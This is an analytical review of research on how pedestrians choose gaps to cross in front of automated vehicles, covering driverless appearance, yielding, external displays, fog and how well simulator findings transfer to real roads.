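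This account fits some awkward results better, because a fixed dislike of the dark would explain both why people in the Leeds simulator were more careful at night and why the fitted visual errors did not correlate with choosiness. The models already contain part of this account, since the researchers built in the dislike of looming as a preference rather than having the program learn it as a way to stay safe. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a dislike of near-collisions, the fit got worse.

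The simplest version of the rule account predicts that fog adds the same amount of time whether or not the pedestrian is in a hurry, and whether the vehicle is a car or a truck. By contrast, the calculation above predicts that fog adds 0.25, 0.59 or 0.82 s, depending on the situation. But a smaller fog effect under a deadline would not show which account is right, because hurried people look at the traffic less, so someone who follows rules might not notice how dim the car is.

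A more decisive experiment would separate how a vehicle looks from how well people can judge when it will arrive. A black car at dusk with clear headlights could look dim and menacing but be as easy to time as an ordinary car. An ordinary-looking car in good light could be hard to time if a row of posts let people see it only in flashes. The researchers would first ask each participant to estimate arrival times, to check that the estimates varied as much for the black car as for an ordinary one, and more for the car behind the posts. They would then offer gaps in random order.

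If people waited for larger gaps only before the dark car, they would be reacting to its appearance. Larger gaps only before the car behind the posts would mean that people allow for their own errors, especially if those whose estimates varied most also added the most time. If people waited for larger gaps before both cars, the size of each increase would show how much appearance and allowing for error each contribute.

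## Whether it matters that no one is driving

Many of the effects described so far first appeared in experiments with human-driven cars, or with simulated cars that could have been human-driven or automated. Automation could change the gap people accept in four ways.

Pedestrians may wait for a longer gap when a vehicle has no driver, because they can't make eye contact to check that they've been seen. They may accept a shorter one if they expect the vehicle to always stop. People who doubt that an AV's sensors work in fog would probably want a longer gap there, and would probably add more time for an AV than for a human driver, who also sees badly in fog. An external display could lengthen or shorten the gap, depending on whether it signals people to wait or to cross.

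### An empty driver's seat

Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, used a real car on a closed road in Delft. In most trials the person in the driver's seat only pretended to drive, or pretended not to, while the passenger controlled the car with a joystick. The 24 participants stepped back from the kerb at the last moment they would still have crossed. This table averages the approaches from the left and from the right:

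| What participants saw | Control | Speed at that moment | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reading a newspaper | Joystick | 11.9 km/h | 7.3 s |
| "Self-driving" signs on hood and door, inattentive driver | Joystick | 11.9 km/h | 7.6 s |
| "Self-driving" sign on roof, inattentive driver | Joystick | 12.3 km/h | 7.1 s |
| Ordinary driver | Joystick | 11.6 km/h | 7.4 s |
| Ordinary driver | By hand | 16.1 km/h | 5.6 s |

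The four joystick versions produced almost the same gap. The car that someone drove by hand got a much shorter one, but it also came faster, because the joystick made it hard to change speed. Speed is enough to explain the difference of nearly 2 s between that car and the "self-driving" ones, so comparing only those cars would not show that automation makes people more cautious. If people had stepped back at a fixed distance, the gap before the faster car would have been 5.3 s, and at a fixed looming rate, 6.3 s.

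However, 9 of the 20 participants with usable interviews thought that someone had driven the car by hand throughout, so for them the experiment hardly tested automation. Fourteen of the 20 who noticed the signs said the signs had influenced them. Seven described feeling less safe, more doubtful or more careful, while three expected the car to stop. Opposite reactions could cancel out in the average, but they should make the gaps vary more from person to person. With the roof sign, which people found the clearest, the gaps varied no more than with the ordinary-looking joystick car, although with 24 people only a large increase would have shown up.

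In a Leeds experiment, Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2019, *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*) asked 20 people wearing headsets to walk across a virtual road in gaps of 3.5 or 5.5 s. The driver of the approaching car looked ahead, looked at a phone or was missing. When the car kept its speed, people crossed in 70% of trials with an attentive driver, 71% with a distracted one and 70% with none. They set off about 0.07 s later with a distracted driver than with an attentive one, but no later when there was no driver. They still said they felt safer and more in control with an attentive driver.

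In both experiments, the missing or inattentive driver affected what people said more than what they did. One reason may be that pedestrians rarely rely on the driver when they choose a gap. In Delft, speed and distance made up 444 of the 736 reasons people gave for stepping back, and eye contact only 28. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites studies in which only 3–4% of pedestrians tried to communicate explicitly with human drivers. At night or in glare, pedestrians often can't see the driver.

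Eye contact may matter more when a car approaches a crossing slowly and the driver and pedestrian have to negotiate who goes first. There is no such negotiation when a pedestrian is choosing a gap between vehicles that keep moving.

### The same car under another name

Researchers can suggest automation by removing the driver, telling people that a vehicle drives itself, or showing them one that looks as if it does.

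Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019), in *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, showed 55 people 360° videos of an automated shuttle and an old Volvo. The vehicles approached at 10 or 20 km/h, and each video stopped when the vehicle was 2 or 4 s away. Participants then said whether they would cross. They said yes in 55.2% of trials with the Volvo and 54.6% of trials with the shuttle without a sign. In the fitted model, the odds ratio for the shuttle was 0.98 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.26).

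Of the 55 participants, 32 knew that the shuttle was automated. They trusted AVs more than the others did (an average of 5.1 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale) but were less willing to cross (51.9% of trials against 58.7%). The team suggests that these participants were more careful because they knew the limits of current AVs.

But those percentages also include the trials with the Volvo. If knowledge of AVs had caused the caution, it should have appeared mainly in front of the shuttle, but the team found no significant interactions between the factors it tested. People who recognised the shuttle may simply have been more careful pedestrians. The shuttle and the Volvo also differed in size and shape, so any effect of automation could be mixed with an effect of appearance.

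A larger and newer experiment avoids that problem. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight clips of real pedestrians meeting cars at crossings without signals. People were presumably driving all the cars, but for each participant the researchers described a random half of the clips as showing self-driving vehicles. The same clip therefore got ratings under both descriptions, and only participants' beliefs about who was driving differed.

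On average, people rated the crossings slightly worse when they thought nobody was driving, mostly for comfort and very little for safety. The team calculated how much more time between the pedestrian and the car would have offset each difference: 0.4 s for the pedestrian's comfort, 0.25 s for whether the car had yielded properly and 0.11 s for safety.

If pedestrians acted on that discomfort, they would want a gap about 0.4 s longer to cross in front of an AV. That effect would be sizeable, close to the port estimate for the deadline but in the opposite direction. However, participants were judging someone else's crossing from a video, and the Delft results show that feeling uneasy about an AV doesn't necessarily change the gap a person accepts. Ye and colleagues also list a study by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 Australians were more willing to cross in front of AVs than in front of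 human-driven cars.

People varied widely around the average. The team estimates that 41% had a bias against AVs equivalent to at least 1 s, and 34% had a bias of that size in favour of them. AVs would have to leave gaps 3.7 s longer than human drivers do for 85% of people to feel equally comfortable.

That last figure is probably too high. The team estimated each person's bias from only eight ratings, and much of the apparent variation is therefore noise. The standard errors average about 3.2 points on the rating scale, while the estimates have a standard deviation of 3.8. Removing the noise leaves a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, equivalent to 1.8 s, and the extra time needed for 85% of people falls to about 2.3 s. The groups with strong views in either direction would also shrink, especially the optimists.

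AVs do not currently seem to leave this extra time. Gill and colleagues cite an analysis of road tests in two US cities and Singapore in which the average time between pedestrian and vehicle was 0.02 to 0.13 s shorter with AVs than with human drivers.

### When the vehicle really does stop

Pedestrians can learn from a label that a vehicle is autonomous, and they also learn from how it behaves. Either could lead them to expect that AVs always stop, and that expectation could strongly affect the gap they accept.

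The earlier calculation gives an idea of how much a pedestrian's best margin shrinks when they think an AV may brake for them, even if they aren't certain it will. It gave a margin of 0.98 s in front of a car, which we assume here never brakes. If the pedestrian instead expects the car to brake in time in half of the cases where they misjudge the gap, a misjudgement does half as much harm on average, and their best margin drops to 0.78 s, the same as under the deadline. If they expect it to brake in time in 80% of those cases, the margin drops to 0.39 s. Above about 85%, the formula no longer gives a best margin, because any waiting is worse than the remaining risk.

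People do seem to learn this from experience, as they did in the endless stream of AVs that Colley and colleagues simulated.

In a virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues (2021), AVs that stopped made people less careful about other traffic. Thirty people aged 21 to 39 and 30 aged 68 to 81 walked across a two-way street. The AVs were easy to recognise and always stopped, while the ordinary cars never gave way. When an AV stopped in the near lane and an ordinary car was approaching in the far lane, people were more likely to cross, accepted shorter gaps and had more collisions than in the other conditions. This pattern appeared in both age groups but was much stronger in the older one.

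The gap that became too short was presumably the one in front of the ordinary car, since the AV had stopped. People may have taken the AV's stopping as a sign that the whole road was safe, or paid so much attention to the AV that they had less time to judge the other lane. Either mistake could also happen when a human driver stops. The experiment had no ordinary cars that gave way, so it can't show whether automation made the problem worse.

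The same participants didn't trust the AVs completely. When AVs approached in both lanes, people started later and took longer to cross, especially younger participants and especially when an AV braked suddenly at close range. So a vehicle that is certain to stop can still make people hesitate if it brakes late.

Evidence on whether pedestrians are bolder around real AVs is mixed. Hulse observed driverless pods in a London space that they shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Of about 67 people whose paths crossed a pod's, 48% went in front of it, 41% went behind and only 11% waited. In earlier studies of human-driven vehicles, 60–65% of pedestrians did not wait. But a fifth of those who went in front of a pod sped up as they crossed, and respondents to a separate survey of 267 people on the whole thought pedestrians were just as vulnerable around AVs as around human-driven vehicles. Hulse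 concludes that the predicted rise in risk-taking did not happen.

The pods were slow enough that a 10 m gap left pedestrians almost 3 s, and no human-driven vehicles used the space for comparison. Pedestrians may therefore have been bold because the vehicles were slow rather than because they were driverless.

In *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues filmed a crossing without signals near an Italian hospital and compared 33 pedestrian encounters with automated shuttles to 135 with human-driven vehicles. The shuttles always gave way, while human drivers failed to in 20% of encounters. Pedestrians stopped for more than a second in 12% of encounters with shuttles and 24% of those with human drivers, but a difference that size could be due to chance in so small a sample. If the difference is real, the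 shuttles' reliable braking explains it at least as well as any belief pedestrians had about automation.

In many experiments, the vehicle described as autonomous cannot brake and drives past at a constant speed, as the trucks did in the study by Ye and colleagues and the pods did in the one by Woodman and colleagues. The label can be almost arbitrary. Ye and colleagues describe the two cars in the looming experiment by Tian and colleagues as automated, but participants saw only two cars that kept their speed.

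The absence of a driver matters most for whether pedestrians expect the vehicle to yield. Participants in the truck study let about five gaps go by before they crossed, so they had repeatedly seen that the trucks were not slowing down. That may be one reason trust in automated trucks had so little effect on the gap they accepted. The results of such experiments should apply equally well to human-driven vehicles that don't stop, but they may overestimate the gaps people would accept in front of AVs with a reputation for stopping.

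Such a reputation could already be forming in the US cities where driverless AVs operate. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed residents who regularly encounter them, and the remark in the title suggests that the novelty can wear off. The Delft participants, however, had no experience of real AVs when they met their supposed one in 2017, so their behaviour is evidence of a first impression.

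### Poor visibility and doubts about sensors

*An empirical investigation of Pedestrians’ crossing behaviors and trust* (KC, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) compared AVs with human-driven cars in 336 virtual crossings of high-speed arterial roads by 56 adults in Louisiana. With AVs, people waited less at the kerb and on the median, crossed faster, had more time to spare and were hit less often.

Trust alone can't easily explain this combination. People who accepted shorter gaps because they trusted AVs would have waited less but should also have had less time to spare, while those who held out for longer gaps because they distrusted AVs would have waited longer. Walking faster could have made up some of the lost time, but a simpler explanation is that the AVs gave way more readily or drove more predictably. In Toronto, by contrast, Kalatian and Farooq found that people waited longer before crossing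 in front of AVs, which also suggests that the details of the simulated traffic matter more than whether the vehicles are labelled autonomous.

Participants had more confidence in human drivers, but they rated AVs as more predictable, dependable, responsible and reliable. Those familiar with AVs waited less at the kerb.

In low visibility, people waited longer but had smaller safety margins. Like the port experiment, this suggests that extra caution doesn't necessarily leave people with more time. The longer wait isn't evidence that they distrusted the AVs' sensors, because poor visibility also makes it harder for pedestrians to judge traffic and for human drivers to see pedestrians. If distrust of sensors played a part, low visibility should have lengthened the wait more for AVs than for human-driven cars. The study's abstract doesn't report the effect of visibility separately for the two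 kinds of vehicle.

Other studies also lack this comparison. The larger Coventry University study, for example, reports the effect of sunny weather only for AVs. There is no good evidence yet that fog makes people especially wary of AVs, although the idea is plausible.

### Following a display

Some designers want to replace the missing driver with a display. In *Virtual Reality Study on Pedestrians’ Perceived Trust in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Ilic, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), trust was almost the same with a driver (4.7) as without one (4.6), so there may not have been much trust for a display to restore. Adding a display to the vehicle raised trust slightly, to 4.9.

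Displays can have a large effect on crossing decisions. In the experiment with videos of the automated shuttle, whether the vehicle was automated made practically no difference, but a green sign on the windscreen doubled the odds that people would say they would cross (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.51 to 2.85), and a red sign cut them by about a third. In the same model, lengthening the gap from 2 to 4 s multiplied the odds by about 3.5. If the odds rose steadily between those two gaps, the green sign had the same effect as adding 1.2 s to the gap, and the red sign had the same effect as removing 0.7 s.

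*Pedestrians' intent to cross in a fully autonomous vehicle environment* (2024), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, looked at when people rely on such messages. Sixty participants watched 10 to 12 AVs drive along a one-lane road and pressed a button when they intended to cross. The gaps were safe, risky or unsafe, and the display read "Cross!" or "Stop!", so the message sometimes contradicted the gap. The researchers put half the participants under time pressure.

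| Situation when people chose to cross | Share of crossings |
|---|---|
| Safe gap | 48% |
| Risky gap | 34% |
| Unsafe gap | 18% |
| Display read "Cross!" | 69% |
| Display read "Stop!" | 31% |

These shares depend partly on how often each gap and message appeared, so they don't directly measure obedience. But people were more inclined to follow a "Cross!" message when the gap was hard to judge or they had already waited a long time. People under time pressure chose to cross sooner and took more risks.

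It makes sense for pedestrians to follow advice when they are least sure of their own judgement, provided the advice is good, but a wrong message also does the most harm then. Few people would believe a "Cross!" sign on a car that is about to pass them, or need one when the road is empty. When the gap is borderline, the sign may decide whether a pedestrian crosses, and the pedestrian has little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

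The pedestrian in the first example had a 2 s margin in a 5 s gap. If a green sign leads them to accept a gap 1.2 s shorter, and the vehicle then keeps its speed, the margin falls to 0.8 s. Someone who steps out because they expect the vehicle to stop may have no margin. A false "Stop!" is a much less serious error, because it usually delays the pedestrian by only a few seconds.

A message can also mislead pedestrians about the rest of the road even when it describes the vehicle correctly. An AV can show that it is about to stop, but "Cross!" implies that the other lane is safe too. The collisions in the experiment by Dommes and colleagues happened without any such instruction. A display that shows only the vehicle's own braking, like the light band that Lee and colleagues tested at night, at least leaves pedestrians a reason to check the other traffic.

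People did not obey displays in every experiment. Clamann and colleagues (2017) told participants that they were late for a job interview and had them cross in front of a van with a screen mounted on it. According to Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, the signs on the screen did not influence how participants crossed. Those participants could watch a real van move, whereas people shown the shuttle saw a three-second clip that ended before they had to decide. Displays may therefore have less influence on a real street, as long as pedestrians can see the vehicle well and take the time to look.

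## Whether simulator results hold on real roads

A simulator can get the accepted gap wrong in seconds and still show correctly whether fog, say, makes it longer or shorter. Suppose that fog really adds f seconds to the gap people accept. If the simulator adds an error of b seconds in clear weather and b′ in fog, the experiment measures a fog effect of

f + (b′ − b)

Simulator errors cancel out if they are equal in the conditions being compared, however large they are. If they differ, the measured effect will be too large or too small, and it could even have the wrong sign.

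### The same gaps on a test track and in a simulator

Schneider and colleagues had three groups of 30 young adults judge gaps of 1 to 5 s between two cars. One group stood beside a test track near Munich, one in a CAVE and one in a virtual copy of the track seen through a headset. Participants stepped forward when they would have started to cross, but did not walk across.

| | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
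|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 s gaps accepted, cars at 30 km/h | 85% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 s gaps accepted, cars at 50 km/h | 85% | 78% | 73% |

For a 3 s gap, people in the simulators stepped forward roughly 0.4 to 0.5 s later than people at the track, who usually moved before the first car had fully passed. Safety margins measured in simulators may therefore be too small.

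The effect of speed is more worrying because it concerns the direction of change. People in both simulators accepted significantly more gaps when the cars were faster, but people at the track did not. The looming model of this effect is based on simulator data. However, the track estimate was imprecise, with a coefficient of 2.0 and an interval from −0.4 to 4.6, which includes the estimates of about 3 from both simulators. Schneider and colleagues report that Feldstein and Dyszak also found that people relied on distance in a headset and on time at a real road, so the speed effect is probably weaker outdoors but may not be absent.

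The differences in seconds between virtual reality and real roads have no consistent direction. Feldstein and Dyszak found that the shortest time to arrival people would accept was about 2 s in the headset and 2.8 s on the real road, so participants were bolder in virtual reality. Ye and colleagues list a study by Angulo and colleagues that found the opposite, with a critical gap of 7 s in virtual reality and 5.12 s at a real crosswalk.

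The type of simulator doesn't predict the error either. Pala, Cavallo and colleagues (*Analysis of Street-Crossing Behavior*, 2021) found that people crossed more often in a headset than in a CAVE. Schneider and colleagues found the reverse, even though several researchers worked on both studies. No single correction would let researchers estimate the gaps people accept on real roads from those they accept in simulators.

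### Indicating a crossing and making one

The way participants respond can affect the results as much as the display does. In *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, Qi and Menozzi had 24 people respond to the same virtual car in two tasks. In one task, they stepped back from the kerb at the last moment they would have crossed, as in the Delft experiment. In the other, they waited until that moment and walked across. Among the 20 people with complete data, the critical gap was more than twice as long when they walked, and they reported more stress.

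The headset doubled every forward movement so that a 7 m road fitted into a 4.1 m space. This should have shortened the gap people needed, so it can't explain why they wanted a longer one. The difference may come partly from the two tasks, because hesitating before stepping back shortens the recorded gap, while people about to walk in front of a car have a reason to go early. The car also changed speed as it approached, so its time to arrival depends on the method of calculation. The factor of two therefore shouldn't be applied to other studies.

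This experiment suggests that step-back studies, like button-press studies, record gaps that are too short. Their comparisons between conditions are distorted only if a condition matters more to people who have to walk across the road. Fear of a truck could matter more to them. The driver's attention apparently did not, since it had no significant effect on the critical gap here, which is consistent with the result from Delft.

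Participants in the port experiment used a hand controller, which falls between the two methods. They had to commit to crossing but could not stumble or run. Being unable to run matters most under a deadline, because hurried people in the Leeds simulator accepted shorter gaps and walked faster. Several of Schneider and colleagues' participants said they would normally adjust their pace to a small gap. People who can't speed up may refuse a gap they would take on a real street, so studies with a fixed walking speed could underestimate how much a deadline shortens the gaps people accept.

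### A Spanish crosswalk and its digital copy

Letting participants walk does not make a simulator fully realistic. *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 people aged 24 to 62 at a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá and in a digital copy of it. An AV approached at 30 km/h and stopped for them, braking either gently over about 39 m or sharply over about 19 m. In half of these runs, a light on the front of the AV changed from red to green to show that it had detected them.

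The team recorded how far away the AV was when people decided to cross:

| Change | Real crosswalk | Virtual crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle instead of sharp braking | Decided when it was farther away | Decided when it was farther away |
| Display added, gentle braking | Decided when it was farther away | Decided when it was farther away |
| Display added, sharp braking | No clear effect | Decided when it was farther away |

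Braking had an effect in the same direction in virtual reality and in the real world, but the display had more influence in virtual reality. Some of the large display effects in other simulator studies may therefore be smaller on a real street.

With the display off, participants wearing the headset let the AV come significantly closer before they decided to cross. Martín Serrano and colleagues describe this as more cautious, because participants were waiting to see whether the AV would stop. The same delay would leave less time to cross if the vehicle kept its speed. Participants also watched the virtual AV for longer and walked slightly more slowly. Half had never worn a headset and another third had worn one only once, so unfamiliarity with headsets may explain part of the difference.

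### Random and fixed trial order

Simulators make it easy to repeat a crossing dozens of times, but the order of the trials can then affect the results. *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (Alam and Bazilinskyy, Eindhoven University of Technology, 2026) compared two groups of 50 people who each saw 40 encounters with an AV. Each person in one group saw them in a different random order, while everyone in the other group saw them in the same fixed order. Participants stayed at the kerb and held down a trigger whenever it felt unsafe to start crossing.

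On average, people marked 34.0% of the time as unsafe with random orders and 34.2% with the fixed one. But the fixed order happened to put more yielding AVs early in the session and more displays late. In that group, people's ratings of how well they understood the AV's intention rose by 0.33 points more per trial than in the random-order group, on a 100-point scale, or about 13 points over the session. This looked like faster learning, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared people who had already seen the same number of trials of the relevant kind.

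Presenting the conditions in a fixed order is a particular problem for claims about practice or impatience. It also weakens comparisons in which one condition always comes last, as the tightest deadline did in Dhoke and Choudhary's experiment.

The matching averages do not justify the growing gaps in the port experiment. A pedestrian who crosses a platoon never sees the remaining gaps, but everyone in Eindhoven completed all 40 trials, so the order could not change which situations went into the average. The trigger task also did not measure accepted gaps.

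### A deadline with nothing at stake

Missing a deadline in a simulator has no real consequences, but even rewards without real value can change how people cross. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler, in *Pedestrian Behavior in Virtual Reality*, asked 36 people to cross a virtual street safely but as fast as possible. Half of them also saw a timer and a score that had no value outside the game. This group gained 15 points for each crossing, lost 40 if a car hit them, and lost one for every 5 s that passed.

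The players accepted gaps that were 0.57 s shorter (95% interval 0.24 to 0.91 s) and walked about 0.4 m/s faster. Their safety margins were only 0.23 s smaller (0.01 to 0.45 s), so they made up for much of the shorter gap, as in the Leeds experiment. As at the port, the gaps grew over time, which makes this result equally ambiguous.

The scoring gave participants little reason to hurry. They lost one point by waiting another 5 s, so the wait was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a collision by more than 2.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the lost seconds more than a rare collision, and that they may have wanted to "win". The researchers also found that the group without the game behaved more like pedestrians on real streets.

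A simulated deadline could affect pedestrians more or less than a real one, because they may treat it as a game. Filming pedestrians as they cross towards a bus stop, with and without a bus about to leave, would show how they respond when being late means missing the bus.

### A truck without wind, and fog on a screen

People may fear a virtual truck even though it can't injure them. When Qi and Menozzi tested virtual collisions with an ordinary car, six of seven volunteers found them scary, and four dodged so abruptly that they risked hitting the wall or the experimenter. In the final experiment, the researchers made the car disappear before it could hit anyone.

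A simulator may not reproduce the difference in fear between a truck and a car. A real truck pushes air at people beside the road and can shake the ground. In a platoon, this happens as each truck passes, just when the next gap opens. If people want longer gaps before trucks out of fear, this preference should be stronger outdoors than at the virtual port. A simulator should reproduce the preference better if it comes from the size-arrival effect, which depends on what people see.

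The display's resolution limits the fog results. The headset in the game experiment had 1,440 pixels across each eye and a nominal field of view of 110°, or roughly 13 pixels per degree, while a person with normal sight can distinguish about 60 points per degree. On such a display, a car 1.95 m wide that is 4 s away at 50 km/h is about 26 pixels wide, and its image grows by only six or seven pixels per second.

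The view is therefore poor even on a clear virtual day. If people already allow extra time because of this, b is large in clear weather and the experiment may underestimate how much fog adds. Coarse images also make distant cars harder to judge, which could explain why speed mattered more in the simulators, as Schneider and colleagues suggest.

A headset also can't reproduce the brightness of fog in daylight or the glare of headlights in fog at night, and virtual rain doesn't cause the discomfort that could make people hurry. The simulator results for bad weather are therefore less reliable than those for deadlines, and even the direction of the effect is less certain.

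### Field tests and observations on the road

Researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin tested people's reactions to a real automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz, Germany, in July and August 2026. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) describes two of their studies. In one, the shuttle approached at different speeds and appeared to drive itself, have a human driver or be remotely controlled. Participants rated the encounter and said how they intended to cross.

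In the initial results, who or what was driving had no significant effect on how people experienced the encounter. As speed increased, people felt slightly less safe and comfortable but found the encounter more efficient. In the other study, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped both substantially affected people's ratings. These results agree with those from Delft, where the vehicle's label hardly changed the gap people accepted. But the announcement reports no accepted gaps, and neither study varied deadlines, vehicle size or visibility.

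Observations on public roads show more natural behaviour than simulators do. Qi and Menozzi describe a 2016 study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, who hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty. Most pedestrians crossed in front of it without difficulty, although it had no external display, and later studies using the same disguise had similar results. These studies, like the observations of pods in London and shuttles in Italy, show that people can cope with a vehicle that seems to have no driver, but they do not give a critical gap.

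No one seems to have published measurements of the gaps pedestrians accept in front of robotaxis or driverless trucks at night or in rain. The vehicles' sensor records could provide these measurements, since AVs track the people around them in all the conditions they operate in. Ports such as Meishan could supply the data on trucks.

To estimate a critical gap, researchers would need data on the gaps pedestrians rejected as well as those they accepted. They would also have to separate encounters in which the AV braked from those in which it kept its speed. Even then, they could not tell from the records which pedestrians were late.
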